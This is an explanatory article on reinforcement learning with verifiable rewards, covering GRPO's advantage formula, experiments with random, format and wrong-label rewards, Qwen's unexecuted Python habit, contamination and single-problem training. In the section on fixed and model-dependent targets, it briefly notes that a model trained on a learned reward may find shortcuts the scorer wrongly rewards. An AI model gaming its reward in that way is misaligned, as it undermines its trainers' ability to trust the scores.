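# Do the gains from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards come from the reward signal?

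## How the training works and what "coming from the reward" can mean

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a problem several times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Most of the work is on mathematics and programming, where a program can compare a final number with the known answer or run code against tests. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gave the method its name. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, brought it wide attention.

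Experiments since 2025 have found that, on some models, assigning rewards by coin toss instead of with a checker produces most of the same benchmark gain. The obvious explanation for why the training works, that the model learns from the rewards which attempts were right, therefore seems incomplete. Saying how much of a gain comes from the reward requires knowing what the training procedure does with a reward, which takes a little algebra.

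### One training step

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampling program picks one according to those probabilities. Training changes these probabilities. The *base model* is the model before the RLVR run under discussion, and a *rollout* is one complete answer sampled from the model during training.

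In *Tulu 3*, the reward for a school arithmetic problem comes from comparing the last number in the rollout with the stored answer. The checker gives 10 points for a match and 0 for anything else. It examines only the final answer, so a rollout with bad reasoning still gets full marks if it ends with the right number. Later work mostly uses 1 and 0, and that version is called the *ground-truth reward*. Earlier work replaced the checker with a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer.

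*Tulu 3* used an older training algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Most of the experiments in this dispute use a later variant, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. RLVR is a choice about where the reward comes from, while GRPO is a method for training on a reward, though people often mention them together. *DeepSeekMath* scored rollouts during training with a learned reward model, not an answer checker.

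For each problem, GRPO samples a group of $G$ rollouts, collects their rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, and gives each rollout an *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. A positive advantage means that the update will make the rollout more likely, a negative one that it will make it less likely.

If two of eight rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The update therefore reinforces each correct rollout about three times as strongly as it discourages each wrong one, and the eight advantages sum to zero. If six of the eight are correct, each correct rollout gets +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. Every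 token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so if a rollout digresses before reaching the right answer, the update reinforces the digression too.

If all eight rollouts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the reward produces no update. (Strictly, the formula then divides zero by zero, so implementations such as *AgentMath* (2025) add a small constant to $\sigma$.) Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the chance that all $G$ rollouts in a group receive the same reward as $p^G + (1-p)^G$ for a problem that the model solves with probability $p$. On a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured solve rates, they put the share of such groups at 44 percent when $G = 8$. Some recipes, such as *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), discard these groups.

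Bay and Yearick also prove that, with 0/1 rewards, the update from one problem is $\sigma$ times the difference between two average directions: the one that makes the rewarded rollouts more likely and the one that makes the unrewarded rollouts more likely. The multiplier $\sigma$ is largest, at 0.5, when half the rollouts are rewarded, and falls to 0.433 when two out of eight are.

That result leaves out two safeguards that the full GRPO objective contains. The trainer adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to increase

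$$F(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{L_1+\dots+L_G}{G}\right] \qquad\qquad L_i=\frac{\ell_{i,1}+\dots+\ell_{i,|y_i|}}{|y_i|}$$

$$\ell_{i,t}=\min\big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

$$r_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of rollout $i$, and $|y_i|$ is the rollout's length. Each token contributes $\ell_{i,t}$, and $L_i$ is the average contribution of the tokens in rollout $i$. The probability ratio $r_{i,t}$ is the probability the model now gives the token divided by the probability it gave when the rollout was sampled, so it starts at 1. For a rollout with positive advantage, raising the ratio raises the objective, which is how a high reward makes the rollout's tokens more probable.

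The clip limits this. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the value in *Tulu 3*'s PPO runs, a token that had probability 0.50 in a correct rollout stops contributing to the gradient once its probability reaches 0.60, because the minimum then selects the clipped term, which is flat. In a wrong rollout, it stops contributing once its probability falls to 0.40. The limit exists because the rollouts come from a slightly outdated copy of the model, and the model should not change much based on outdated data. The clip has no effect on the first gradient step after sampling, when every ratio is still exactly 1, so it matters only if the trainer takes several steps on the same batch of rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* took a single step per batch, so its clip had no effect. One theory of the random-reward results, discussed later, depends on the clip.

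The last term, with weight $\beta$, penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. *DeepSeekMath* sets the weight to 0.04. *AgentMath* and *Reasoning Curriculum* drop the term so that the model can explore more freely.

### The tests, the models and pass@k

Most of the evidence comes from three sets of competition problems. MATH-500 contains 500 problems from MATH, a larger dataset of competition mathematics. AMC problems come from the American Mathematics Competitions, and AIME problems from the harder American Invitational Mathematics Examination, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

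The 2024 AIME set has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. A model that solves about half of them, with one attempt at each, has a standard error of roughly 9 points. The same calculation for MATH-500 gives about 2 points. Researchers often average over several attempts per question, which removes some of this noise, but 30 questions is still a narrow sample.

Experimenters need models whose parameters they can download and train, and they often use four such families. Qwen2.5 is a general-purpose family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Qwen2.5-Math is its version with extra pretraining on mathematics. Llama 3 comes from Meta, and OLMo 2 comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which also publishes the model's training data.

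The model families differ widely in accuracy before any RLVR. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports starting MATH-500 accuracy of 49.4 percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 41.6 for Qwen2.5-7B, 36.8 for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and 9.0 for OLMo2-7B (7B and 8B mean 7 and 8 billion parameters). It also notes that Qwen had become the default choice for open RLVR research, and that many papers drew their conclusions from it alone.

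Accuracy on a single attempt is one way to score a model. Another is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct. To estimate it, one samples $n$ answers, with $n \geq k$, counts the $c$ correct ones, and computes

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible selections of $k$ answers that contain no correct answer. With 100 samples, 5 of them correct, and $k = 10$, the formula gives about 0.42. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced this estimator because the more natural shortcut, $1-(1-c/n)^k$, is too low on average. In the example, the shortcut gives 0.40.

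For small $k$, the measure reflects how often a model gets a problem right, while for large $k$ it comes closer to measuring whether the model can get it right at all. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used values up to $k = 1024$ on AIME to compare trained models with their base models in this second sense.

### Four places a gain can come from

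Suppose a model scores 50 percent on MATH-500 before RLVR and 75 percent after. The 25-point gain has four possible explanations, which can all be true at once.

One is information in the reward about which answers are right. A convenient measure is the *reward informativeness*, $J$, which is the chance that a correct answer earns the reward minus the chance that an incorrect one does. A perfect checker has $J = 1$, a coin toss has $J = 0$, and a checker that rewards every wrong answer and no right ones has $J = -1$. A checker that accepts 90 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones has $J = 0.7$.

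In a simplified version of the training, $J$ scales the average update. This version leaves out the clip, the drift penalty and the division by $\sigma$, and the chance of a reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. The expected reward is then $b + Jp$, where $b$ is the chance that a wrong answer earns the reward and $p$ is the probability that the model solves the problem. Only $p$ depends on the model, so the average update is proportional to $J$ times the gradient of $p$, the direction in which the success rate climbs fastest. A coin-toss reward has $J = 0$, which makes the average update zero, so any gain under it must come from something other than the information in the reward.

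The update rule could also be a source of the gains. The advantage formula uses only the rewards, whether or not they track correctness. If a coin toss decides each reward and two rollouts out of eight are rewarded, those two still get an advantage of +1.73 and the rest get −0.58. A group produces no update when all its rewards are the same. With a fair coin, this happens to a group of eight only once in 128 times, whereas it can happen often when rewards depend on correct answers. Random rewards therefore change the model a lot even though they carry no information. Over many tosses the updates should cancel out, but a single run can still drift, and clipping may bias the average update towards tokens that were already probable.

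Abilities already in the base model are a third ingredient. GRPO can reinforce only rollouts that the model actually produced. Training that makes the base model's existing correct answers more frequent, without adding new ones, is called *sharpening*. Yue and colleagues argue that current RLVR does essentially this. The algorithm alone does not guarantee it, because many small steps could in principle lead a model to answers that its base version would practically never have written. Experiments are needed to show whether that happens.

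Finally, scores may rise without the model getting better at mathematics. If MATH-500 problems or their answers were in the model's earlier training data (*contamination*), a higher score may reflect better recall of leaked answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) links the gains from meaningless rewards to memorized questions of this kind. The baseline score may also be too low because the base model solves some problems but doesn't put the answer where the grading program checks for it. Training that fixes only the layout will then look like progress in mathematics. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, find the literature divided over whether clipping, contamination or evaluation artifacts explain the results with random rewards.

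These four play different roles, so it would be a mistake to treat them as shares of a single total. The reward's information and the update rule are possible causes of the change in the model. The base model's abilities are what those causes acted on. Measurement faults concern whether the score tracks mathematical ability.

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating "the ability was already there" and "the reward did nothing" as the same claim. Suppose that training with the ground-truth reward raises the base model's success rate on the earlier problem from 5 in 100 to 80 in 100. The ability was already there, since the base model could sometimes solve the problem. But nearly all of the improvement came from the information in the reward, because without the checker the trainer could not have told the 5 correct answers from the 95 wrong ones and would have had no grounds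 for reinforcing one over another.

So a high pass@k in the base model is evidence about where the ability came from, but it provides very little evidence about what the reward contributed. Finding out the reward's contribution requires changing the reward and running the training again.

Shao and colleagues report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, against 29.1 points for ground-truth rewards. Ground-truth rewards therefore raised the score by 7.7 points more than random rewards did, for that model, on that benchmark, after that much training. It doesn't follow that the other 74 percent of the ordinary gain has nothing to do with the reward's information. The random-reward run shows that this model can achieve most of the gain without that information, but the run with ground-truth rewards may have reached a similar score in a different way.

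### Fixed and model-dependent targets

A separate question is whether RLVR has *loop stability*, meaning that accuracy holds up as training continues. RLVR repeatedly trains a model on its own scored output, and in such a loop accuracy may collapse, or the model may drift towards bad answers that score well.

A common explanation for RLVR's stability is that its target is fixed. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that a reward assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit as training continues, because the model being trained may find shortcuts that the scoring model wrongly rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that DeepSeek therefore used only rule-based rewards in the reasoning stage and kept model-based preference rewards for a later stage.

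A *fixed target* is a scoring standard that does not change as the model changes, such as a stored answer key. A *model-dependent target* is one that the trainer computes from the current model's own outputs, such as its most common answer to a problem or its confidence in an answer. Two methods that look almost the same can differ in which kind they use. In one experiment, Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers per problem from the base model and used the most common answer as the label throughout training. That target is fixed, though some of the labels are wrong. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a method they compare it with, also rewards agreement with the most common answer, but its target is model-dependent because it recomputes that answer from the current model during training.

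These definitions show that the usual explanation is imprecise, because being fixed, being correct and being hard to exploit are separate properties. An answer key is fixed, correct and fairly hard to exploit. A reward model that nobody retrains is also fixed, but it is what *DeepSeek-R1* warns about. *DeepSeekMath* treated a fixed reward model as a possible problem. It experimented with retraining the reward model on fresh samples from the changing policy, because an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise a newer policy.

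Results with meaningless rewards make the explanation less certain. Shao and colleagues found that once their random-reward runs had reached high accuracy, they kept it until the runs ended, after a few hundred steps. A random reward meets the definition of a fixed target, because its odds do not change as the model changes, but it carries no information about the right answer. Perhaps a fixed target is enough to keep accuracy stable, even one that carries no such information. Or perhaps the stability comes from something else in the recipe, such as the clip or the shortness of the runs, and has been wrongly attributed to the answer key.

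## Experiments that replace the correct reward with a weak, wrong or random one

The coin-toss result comes from a larger experiment in which Shao and colleagues trained ten models with five different rewards and kept the rest of the training recipe the same. This makes the experiment a fairly direct test of what the reward contributes.

The training problems came from DeepScaleR, a public collection of mathematics problems with known answers. The model wrote 16 rollouts for each of 64 problems, and the trainer split those 1,024 rollouts into eight batches and took one gradient step on each. Taking several steps on the same rollouts lets the clip take effect, which Shao and colleagues' explanation of the random-reward gains requires. They left out the drift penalty so that they would have one less influence to disentangle. A run took about 24 hours on eight data-centre GPUs.

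### The five rewards

Every reward is 0 or 1. A rollout earns the 1 under these conditions:

- Ground truth: its final answer matches the known answer.
- Majority vote: its final answer matches the base model's most common answer, the fixed label described earlier.
- Format: it contains a typeset box with something inside. The standard Qwen2.5-Math prompt asks for the final answer in such a box, and this reward ignores what the answer is.
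- Incorrect label: its final answer matches a label known to be wrong. Shao and colleagues took the majority-vote labels, kept only the problems where the label was wrong, and trained on those.
- Random: a coin comes up heads. The main runs use a probability of 0.5.

The random reward has a reward informativeness $J$ of exactly 0. The format reward carries some information early in training, but only about which answers the grader can read. The grading program reads the answer from the box, so an answer without a box counts as wrong. Before training, 78.9 percent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500 were in a readable format and 49.4 percent were correct. If "readable" means "boxed", every correct answer would have earned the format reward, along with about 58 percent of the wrong ones. That gives $J \approx 0.42$ on MATH-500 at the start, shrinking towards 0 as the model learns to box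 everything.

The incorrect-label reward has a negative $J$, because some wrong answers earn it and correct answers never do. $J$ stays above −1 because wrong answers that differ from the wrong label earn nothing. *Reasoning or Memorization?*, a 2025 paper on contamination, uses a harsher "inverted" reward that gives 1 to every wrong answer and 0 to every right one. The incorrect-label run changes the training problems as well as the reward. It uses problems that the base model usually gets wrong, which are probably harder on average than those in the other runs.

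### Results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B

All five rewards produced large gains on MATH-500. The table shows these gains in percentage points above the starting accuracy of 49.4 percent. The step-300 column contains the headline results, which are averaged over ten training steps. The step-150 column comes from accuracies that Shao and colleagues report in a separate analysis of the same model.

| Reward | $J$ at the start | Gain at step 150 | Gain at step 300 |
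|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 1 | 28.8 | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | positive if most labels are right | 27.0 | 27.1 |
| Incorrect label | negative | 24.2 | 24.1 |
| Random | 0 | 15.6 | 21.4 |
| Format | positive, then shrinking | 22.0 | 13.8 |

The two-point gap between majority vote and ground truth is about the size of the noise on a 500-question test. The gap between random and ground truth is larger, but it depends on when training stops. The random reward had produced 54 percent of the ground-truth gain at step 150 and 74 percent by step 300, so the claim that random rewards give three quarters of the gain describes only the later stopping point. The format reward was ahead of the random reward at step 150 but well behind it at step 300.

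The random reward was also the slowest to raise accuracy. The other rewards had raised it substantially within 50 steps, and on the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B the random reward took more than 100 steps to have much effect. Shao and colleagues also varied the probability of reward. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.001 all eventually raised the 7B model's accuracy by 15 to 20 points, while a probability of 0 changed nothing, as the advantage formula predicts.

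The most surprising result is the one with a reward probability of 0.001. With 16 rollouts per problem, the chance that a group contains any reward is $1 - 0.999^{16} \approx 1.6$ percent, or about one problem in each batch of 64. In that group, one randomly rewarded rollout gets an advantage of +3.87 and the other fifteen get −0.26. The model still improved, even though nearly all of its training signal came from these random rewards.

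The incorrect-label result is odd in a different way. In the simplified version of the training, a negative $J$ lowers accuracy, but here accuracy rose by 24 points. Shao and colleagues suggest that many wrong labels are close to the right answer, so a rollout that reaches one contains mostly sound reasoning. They also suggest that the reward partly acts as a format reward, because a rollout can match a label only if the program can read its answer. In slides for a talk on the work, they add that a few "incorrect" labels may be variants of the correct answer that the answer extractor failed to recognise. They did not test these explanations separately, but each implies that $J$, which depends only on whether the final answer is right, misses some of the information in this reward.

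The result refutes the claim that Qwen2.5-Math-7B needs a correct reward to make a large gain on MATH-500. It doesn't show that a correct reward contributes nothing, and the analysis of Python code below suggests that the ground-truth run reached its score in a different way.

It also does not show what would happen in a much larger run. One of the co-authors makes this point in a May 2025 Interconnects post, *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*. The co-author describes academic RLVR as small in scale next to the training at leading companies, and offers a "guess" that OpenAI's o1 spent 1 to 3 percent of its compute on post-training and the later o3 perhaps 10 to 30 percent. The co-author expects reinforcement learning on that scale to teach new behaviours as well as bring out old ones. This is reasonable, but a day's training on eight GPUs is not evidence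 for or against it.

Sources report different gains for the same experiment. The Interconnects post gives 24.6 points for ground truth, 23.2 for majority vote, 21.2 for incorrect labels, 19.8 for format and 15.8 for random. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who argue that Shao and colleagues understate the starting accuracies, quote an abstract with 28.8 for ground truth, 26.5 for majority vote, 24.6 for incorrect labels, 16.4 for format and 21.4 for random. Some of the difference probably comes from when training stopped, since an early figure caption by Shao and colleagues refers to 150 training steps and the June 2025 version to 300. The abstract of their February 2026 revision still gives 29.1 for ground truth and 21.4 for random. This section's detailed results come from the June 2025 version. In every set, ground truth produces the largest gain and random rewards produce a gain of at least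 15 points.

### Older and newer competition problems

The AMC results show the same general pattern, but the exact numbers are not usable. The June 2025 text gives AMC gains of 13.8, 24.1 and 21.4 points for the format, incorrect and random rewards. These are the same as the MATH-500 gains, so they are almost certainly a copying mistake.

The format, incorrect and random rewards raised accuracy much more on the AIME 2024 problems than on the 2025 ones. On the 2024 problems, ground truth added 15.3 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy, the format reward 10.3, and the incorrect and random rewards 10.2 each. On the 2025 problems, the rewards other than ground truth changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and ground truth had a clear advantage. The 2025 problems were written after every model in the study was released, so they could not have been in those models' training data.

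Shao and colleagues think that the 2025 problems are further from what Qwen learned in pretraining, so there is less for spurious rewards to bring out. The obvious alternative explanation is contamination of the older tests. Either way, most of the benefit of the uninformative rewards disappeared on the one test that was new to the models, while ground-truth rewards still did better. This is some of the best evidence in the paper that the reward's information matters, but it is thin, because a gain of 4.5 points on AIME is little more than one question. Shao and colleagues average over eight attempts and still warn against interpreting differences below about 2 points.

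### Other models

The same rewards mostly failed to improve models from outside the Qwen family. OLMo2-7B and OLMo2-7B-SFT, a version with extra instruction training, improved substantially only with ground truth. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct improved on AIME 2024 with ground truth and majority vote but not with the other three rewards. Several combinations of model and reward reduced accuracy, including OLMo2-7B-SFT with the format reward and with incorrect labels.

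The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models fall in between. Both the 7B and the 1.5B version gained clearly from every reward except the random one, and smaller models were less likely to benefit from random rewards. The strongest random-reward results therefore come from Qwen2.5-Math specifically, rather than from Qwen models in general. However, gains from random rewards may not be unique to Qwen2.5-Math. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards in RLVR, cites later work that also found them on non-Qwen models, and treats the explanation as an open question.

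The update rule can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO would then have improved Llama and OLMo at mathematics whatever reward it received. Something about the base model has to matter too. On OLMo2-7B, the gain did depend on information in the reward, since ground truth produced a gain and the random reward did not, but on Qwen2.5-Math-7B a large gain was possible without that information.

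Shao and colleagues also tried three models that had already been through reinforcement learning. Two Qwen2.5 Instruct models barely improved with any reward, including ground truth, probably because earlier training had already produced the gains this method could give. A Llama model from the *Tulu 3* project still gained a little on MATH-500 with ground truth. The failure of random rewards on the two Qwen models is uninformative, because the correct reward didn't work on them either.

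Shao and colleagues recommend that other researchers test new methods on several model families and include spurious rewards as a control. The control is easy to run, and it would reveal when a method's gains on Qwen could have come from any reward.

### Python that never runs

To explain the difference between models, Shao and colleagues looked at how each one writes its answers before RLVR. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often solves a problem by writing a Python program, even though it has no means of running one. When asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it writes a short program, then a line of "output", 10.816653826391969, and then converts this to the exact answer, $3\sqrt{13}$. The model predicted the output token by token, as it does any other text, yet it is right to the last digit. When the model converts 999 to base six the same way, it wrongly gives the output as 4323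 instead of 4343.

Shao and colleagues call this *code reasoning* and count an answer as code reasoning if it contains the word "python". The table's first three columns of figures describe the models' answers on MATH-500 before any RLVR. The last column gives the change in accuracy when the experimenters forced each answer to begin with a sentence announcing a solution in Python.

| Model | Answers with Python (%) | Accuracy with Python (%) | Accuracy without (%) | Change when forced to use Python (points) |
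|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0 | 60.9 | 28.0 | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6 | 52.6 | 17.2 | +24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2 | 39.9 | 61.5 | −19.4 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0 | 21.0 | 40.0 | −2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | n/a | 3.0 | +10.0 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0 | n/a | 9.0 | −1.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | n/a | 36.8 | −21.6 |

The June 2025 version gives two values for Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on answers without Python, 28.0 percent in the introduction and 35.0 percent in the table of code frequencies. Only the lower value fits the rest of the data, since $0.65 \times 60.9 + 0.35 \times 28.0 = 49.4$, which is the model's overall accuracy. The same calculation also gives the overall accuracy of the other three models that write Python. The 35.0 may have been entered in the wrong cell, since it is also the percentage of answers without Python.

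The two Qwen2.5-Math models are much more accurate when their answers contain Python, and they use it more as training proceeds. With most rewards, the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers containing Python rose from 65 to around 90 percent within 15 steps. With the random reward, the share rose more slowly, to 95.6 percent, and accuracy rose with it.

Python use and accuracy rising together is only weak evidence that one caused the other, so Shao and colleagues also sorted the 500 test problems by whether the model used Python or ordinary prose before training and at step 150. Problems on which the model switched from prose to Python accounted for 58.3 percent of the gain, averaged over the five rewards, but the share varied widely between rewards. The following shares for each reward are calculated from the paper's problem counts and accuracies.

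| Reward | Accuracy at step 150 (%) | Answers with Python at step 150 (%) | Share of gain from problems that switched from prose to Python (%) | Share from problems that stayed in prose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 78.2 | 47 | 25 | 43 |
| Majority vote | 76.4 | 72 | 50 | 21 |
| Incorrect label | 73.6 | 86 | 59 | 15 |
| Format | 71.4 | 93 | 75 | 7 |
| Random | 65.0 | 82 | 82 | 21 |

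(The shares for the random reward add up to more than 100 because problems that the model solved in Python both before and after training became slightly less accurate, from 61.2 to 57.8 percent.)

Almost all of the gain from the random reward came from the switch to Python. On problems where the model was already writing Python and kept doing so, the random reward produced no improvement. This fits the idea that the random reward changed how often the model used a method it already had, without making it better at that method.

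### Tests of the Python explanation

If using Python more often improves results, other ways of increasing its use should help too. Prompting Qwen2.5-Math-7B to use Python added 15.0 points without any training. Shao and colleagues also trained models with a reward for any answer containing the word "python". Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was using Python in more than 99 percent of its answers. The Qwen2.5-Math models gained at least as much from this training as from the prompt, but other models gained little.

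However, a follow-up post by the same group, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text adds 19.4 points for the same model, more than the 15 points from the instruction to use Python. The 15-point gain therefore can't be confidently credited to Python alone. The drops for Llama and Qwen2.5-7B are harder to dismiss, since they at least show that forcing models to use Python doesn't help in general.

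On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Python is both the more common method and the more accurate one, so favoring the better method and merely amplifying the usual one would have the same result. Qwen2.5-7B makes it possible to distinguish the two, because it uses Python 92 percent of the time but does better without it. On that model, ground truth, majority vote and even incorrect labels reduced the use of Python, while the format and random rewards did not. In the runs that changed the model's method, problems that moved from Python to prose accounted for 93.9 percent of the gain. On OLMo2-7B-SFT, which also overuses Python, only ground truth and majority vote reduced its use.

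A reward therefore seems to need some information in it to favour the better method when that method is also the rarer one. The random reward seems to have worked on Qwen2.5-Math-7B by luck, because the model already favoured the better method. Shao and colleagues argue that the clip makes random rewards favour common behaviour. The incorrect-label reward seems to carry some information, since it moved Qwen2.5-7B towards the better method.

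Shao and colleagues then ran the reverse test, using compound rewards given only if an answer meets the original condition and contains no Python. The format reward no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as their explanation predicts, but the incorrect-label reward still did, by as much as before on MATH-500 and by less on AMC and AIME. The ground-truth reward also still produced gains. For OLMo2-7B-SFT, which is poor at Python, the no-Python condition turned losses into gains of 8.9 points with the format reward and 5.5 points with the incorrect-label reward.

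The paper reports no such test for the random reward, and a clean one seems hard to design. A coin-toss reward given only when the answer avoids Python is no longer random, because it trains the model to avoid Python. This method therefore can't test the random reward, whose gains depend most on the switch to Python.

Training can also exploit habits other than writing Python. The Qwen2.5-Math models tend to repeat themselves, and a reward that penalised any string repeated more than ten times raised their accuracy on MATH-500 and AMC, with little or no benefit to other models. Shao and colleagues therefore present code reasoning as a case study and expect that other such habits exist, which the remaining gains from incorrect labels also suggest.

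### Where the ground-truth run differs

Training with ground-truth rewards also increases the use of Python at first, but it later falls while the accuracy of prose answers keeps rising. By step 150, the model was writing Python for 237 of the 500 problems, down from 325 before training, and 82 percent of its prose answers were correct, up from 28 percent.

Some of that rise could be due to the change in which problems the model answered in prose. But accuracy also rose from 28 to 88 percent on the 103 problems it answered in prose both times. The model switched from Python to prose on another 160 problems, and its accuracy on them rose from 58 to 78 percent. With the random reward, it made that switch on only 57 problems.

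Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learns something real from correct rewards. That may well be right, but part of the rise in prose accuracy may come from fewer answers that lack a box or repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. Spurious rewards also improved prose answers, though on far fewer problems. With the random reward, the model answered only 33 problems in prose throughout, and its accuracy on those rose from 45.5 to 93.9 percent.

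By step 150, the random-reward and ground-truth runs had improved for largely different reasons. The switch from prose to Python accounts for about 64 of the 78 additional problems that the random-reward model got right, and for 36 of the 144 that the ground-truth model did. The switch would have accounted for a larger share of the ground-truth gain earlier in training, when that model went through a period of heavy Python use. Subtracting the random-reward gain from the ground-truth gain therefore does not isolate the contribution of the reward's information.

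## Experiments that train on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one mathematics problem and got about the same accuracy as from training on 1,209. Unlike Shao and colleagues, who kept the training problems and made the reward worse, they kept the reward and changed the number of problems, so their result isn't further evidence that the reward does very little.

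### One problem against 1,209

To choose the problem, Wang and colleagues trained the model for 500 steps on 1,209 problems drawn at random from DeepScaleR. They recorded its accuracy on each problem in each pass through the data, then ranked the problems by how much that accuracy varied. In the top-ranked problem, the pressure of wind on a sail is $P = kAV^3$, where $A$ is the sail's area and $V$ is the wind speed. The model has to find $k$ from one set of values and then solve for $V$. The answer is $\sqrt[3]{2048} \approx 12.70$, but the stored label is 12.8. The base model could already nearly solve this problem. Of 128 sampled answers, 57.8 percent were 12.7 or 12.70, and 6.3 percent were 12.8.

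Each training batch held 128 copies of the problem, and the model wrote 8 rollouts for each copy, or 1,024 per step. Runs on this model lasted up to 2,000 steps. The loss included a small drift penalty and an entropy term that pushed the model towards more varied output. Policy entropy measures how spread out the model's choices are.

The best single problem was a different one, about a circle through three points. Training on it raised MATH-500 accuracy from 36.0 to 73.6 percent, the same accuracy reached by training on all 1,209 problems. Average accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6 to 35.7 percent, compared with 35.9 percent for the full set. These figures come from whichever saved version of the model had the best benchmark average, which inflates the results for both the single problem and the full set.

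The sail problem did almost as well. Wang and colleagues also trained other models on it. The table gives average accuracy on the six benchmarks. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the gain from training on one problem as a share of the gain from training on the full set.

| Model | Before (%) | 1 problem (%) | 16 problems (%) | 1,209 problems (%) | Share of full gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
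| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | n/a | 35.9 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.5 | 42.8 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 21.0 | 22.0 | 65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | n/a | 19.8 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 47.9 | 49.1 | 59 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 35.6 | 37.1 | n/a | 38.2 | 58 |

The near-perfect match holds for the model that Wang and colleagues used to pick the problem. On other models, training on one problem gives a smaller share of the gain, though the gains for the Llama and Instruct models are so small that their shares are mostly noise. Training on sixteen problems closes most of the gap in every case with a reported result.

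The choice of problem matters too. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 14 different problems, one at a time. Training on 12 of them raised MATH-500 accuracy by 28 to 38 points. The gain was only 18 points for a problem with a wrong label and 9 points for one that was too hard. The model almost never earned a reward on either.

A format reward alone gives a gain of about 29 points, so a gain of 28 is less impressive than it sounds. On the sail problem, the format reward raised the six-benchmark average by 11.6 points, compared with 17.4 for the ordinary reward. About two thirds of the gain therefore did not require checking the answer.

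This format gain probably involves more than putting finished answers in boxes. When Wang and colleagues had another language model judge the answers whether or not they were boxed, the base model scored 35.8 percent on MATH-500, almost the same as before. But as many as 40 percent of its answers on that test ended in repetition, which can keep the model from reaching a final answer. Learning to stop and answer could explain much of the improvement.

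### Transfer, and improvement after the problem is solved

The gains spread beyond the topic of the training problem. Training on the circle problem raised accuracy on MATH-500's geometry questions from 39.0 to 63.4 percent, and it raised accuracy on the number theory questions even more, from 24.2 to 83.9 percent. Training on one of the number theory problems improved number theory accuracy less than training on a precalculus problem did. The circle problem also raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 48.0 to 55.8 percent, while training on the full set of 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2 percent.

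Accuracy on the training problem approached 100 percent before step 100, yet the benchmark scores kept rising. The average rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 with the sail problem, and by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 with the circle problem. Wang and colleagues call this *post-saturation generalization*.

A group in which every rollout is correct produces no update from the reward, but the model still failed occasionally. At 99 percent success, a group of eight has a $1 - 0.99^8 \approx 7.7$ percent chance of containing at least one failure, so about 10 of the 128 groups in a step still produce an update. In a group with one failure, the failed rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 and the seven correct ones get +0.38 each. Late in training, then, the reward acts mostly as a strong penalty on rare mistakes.

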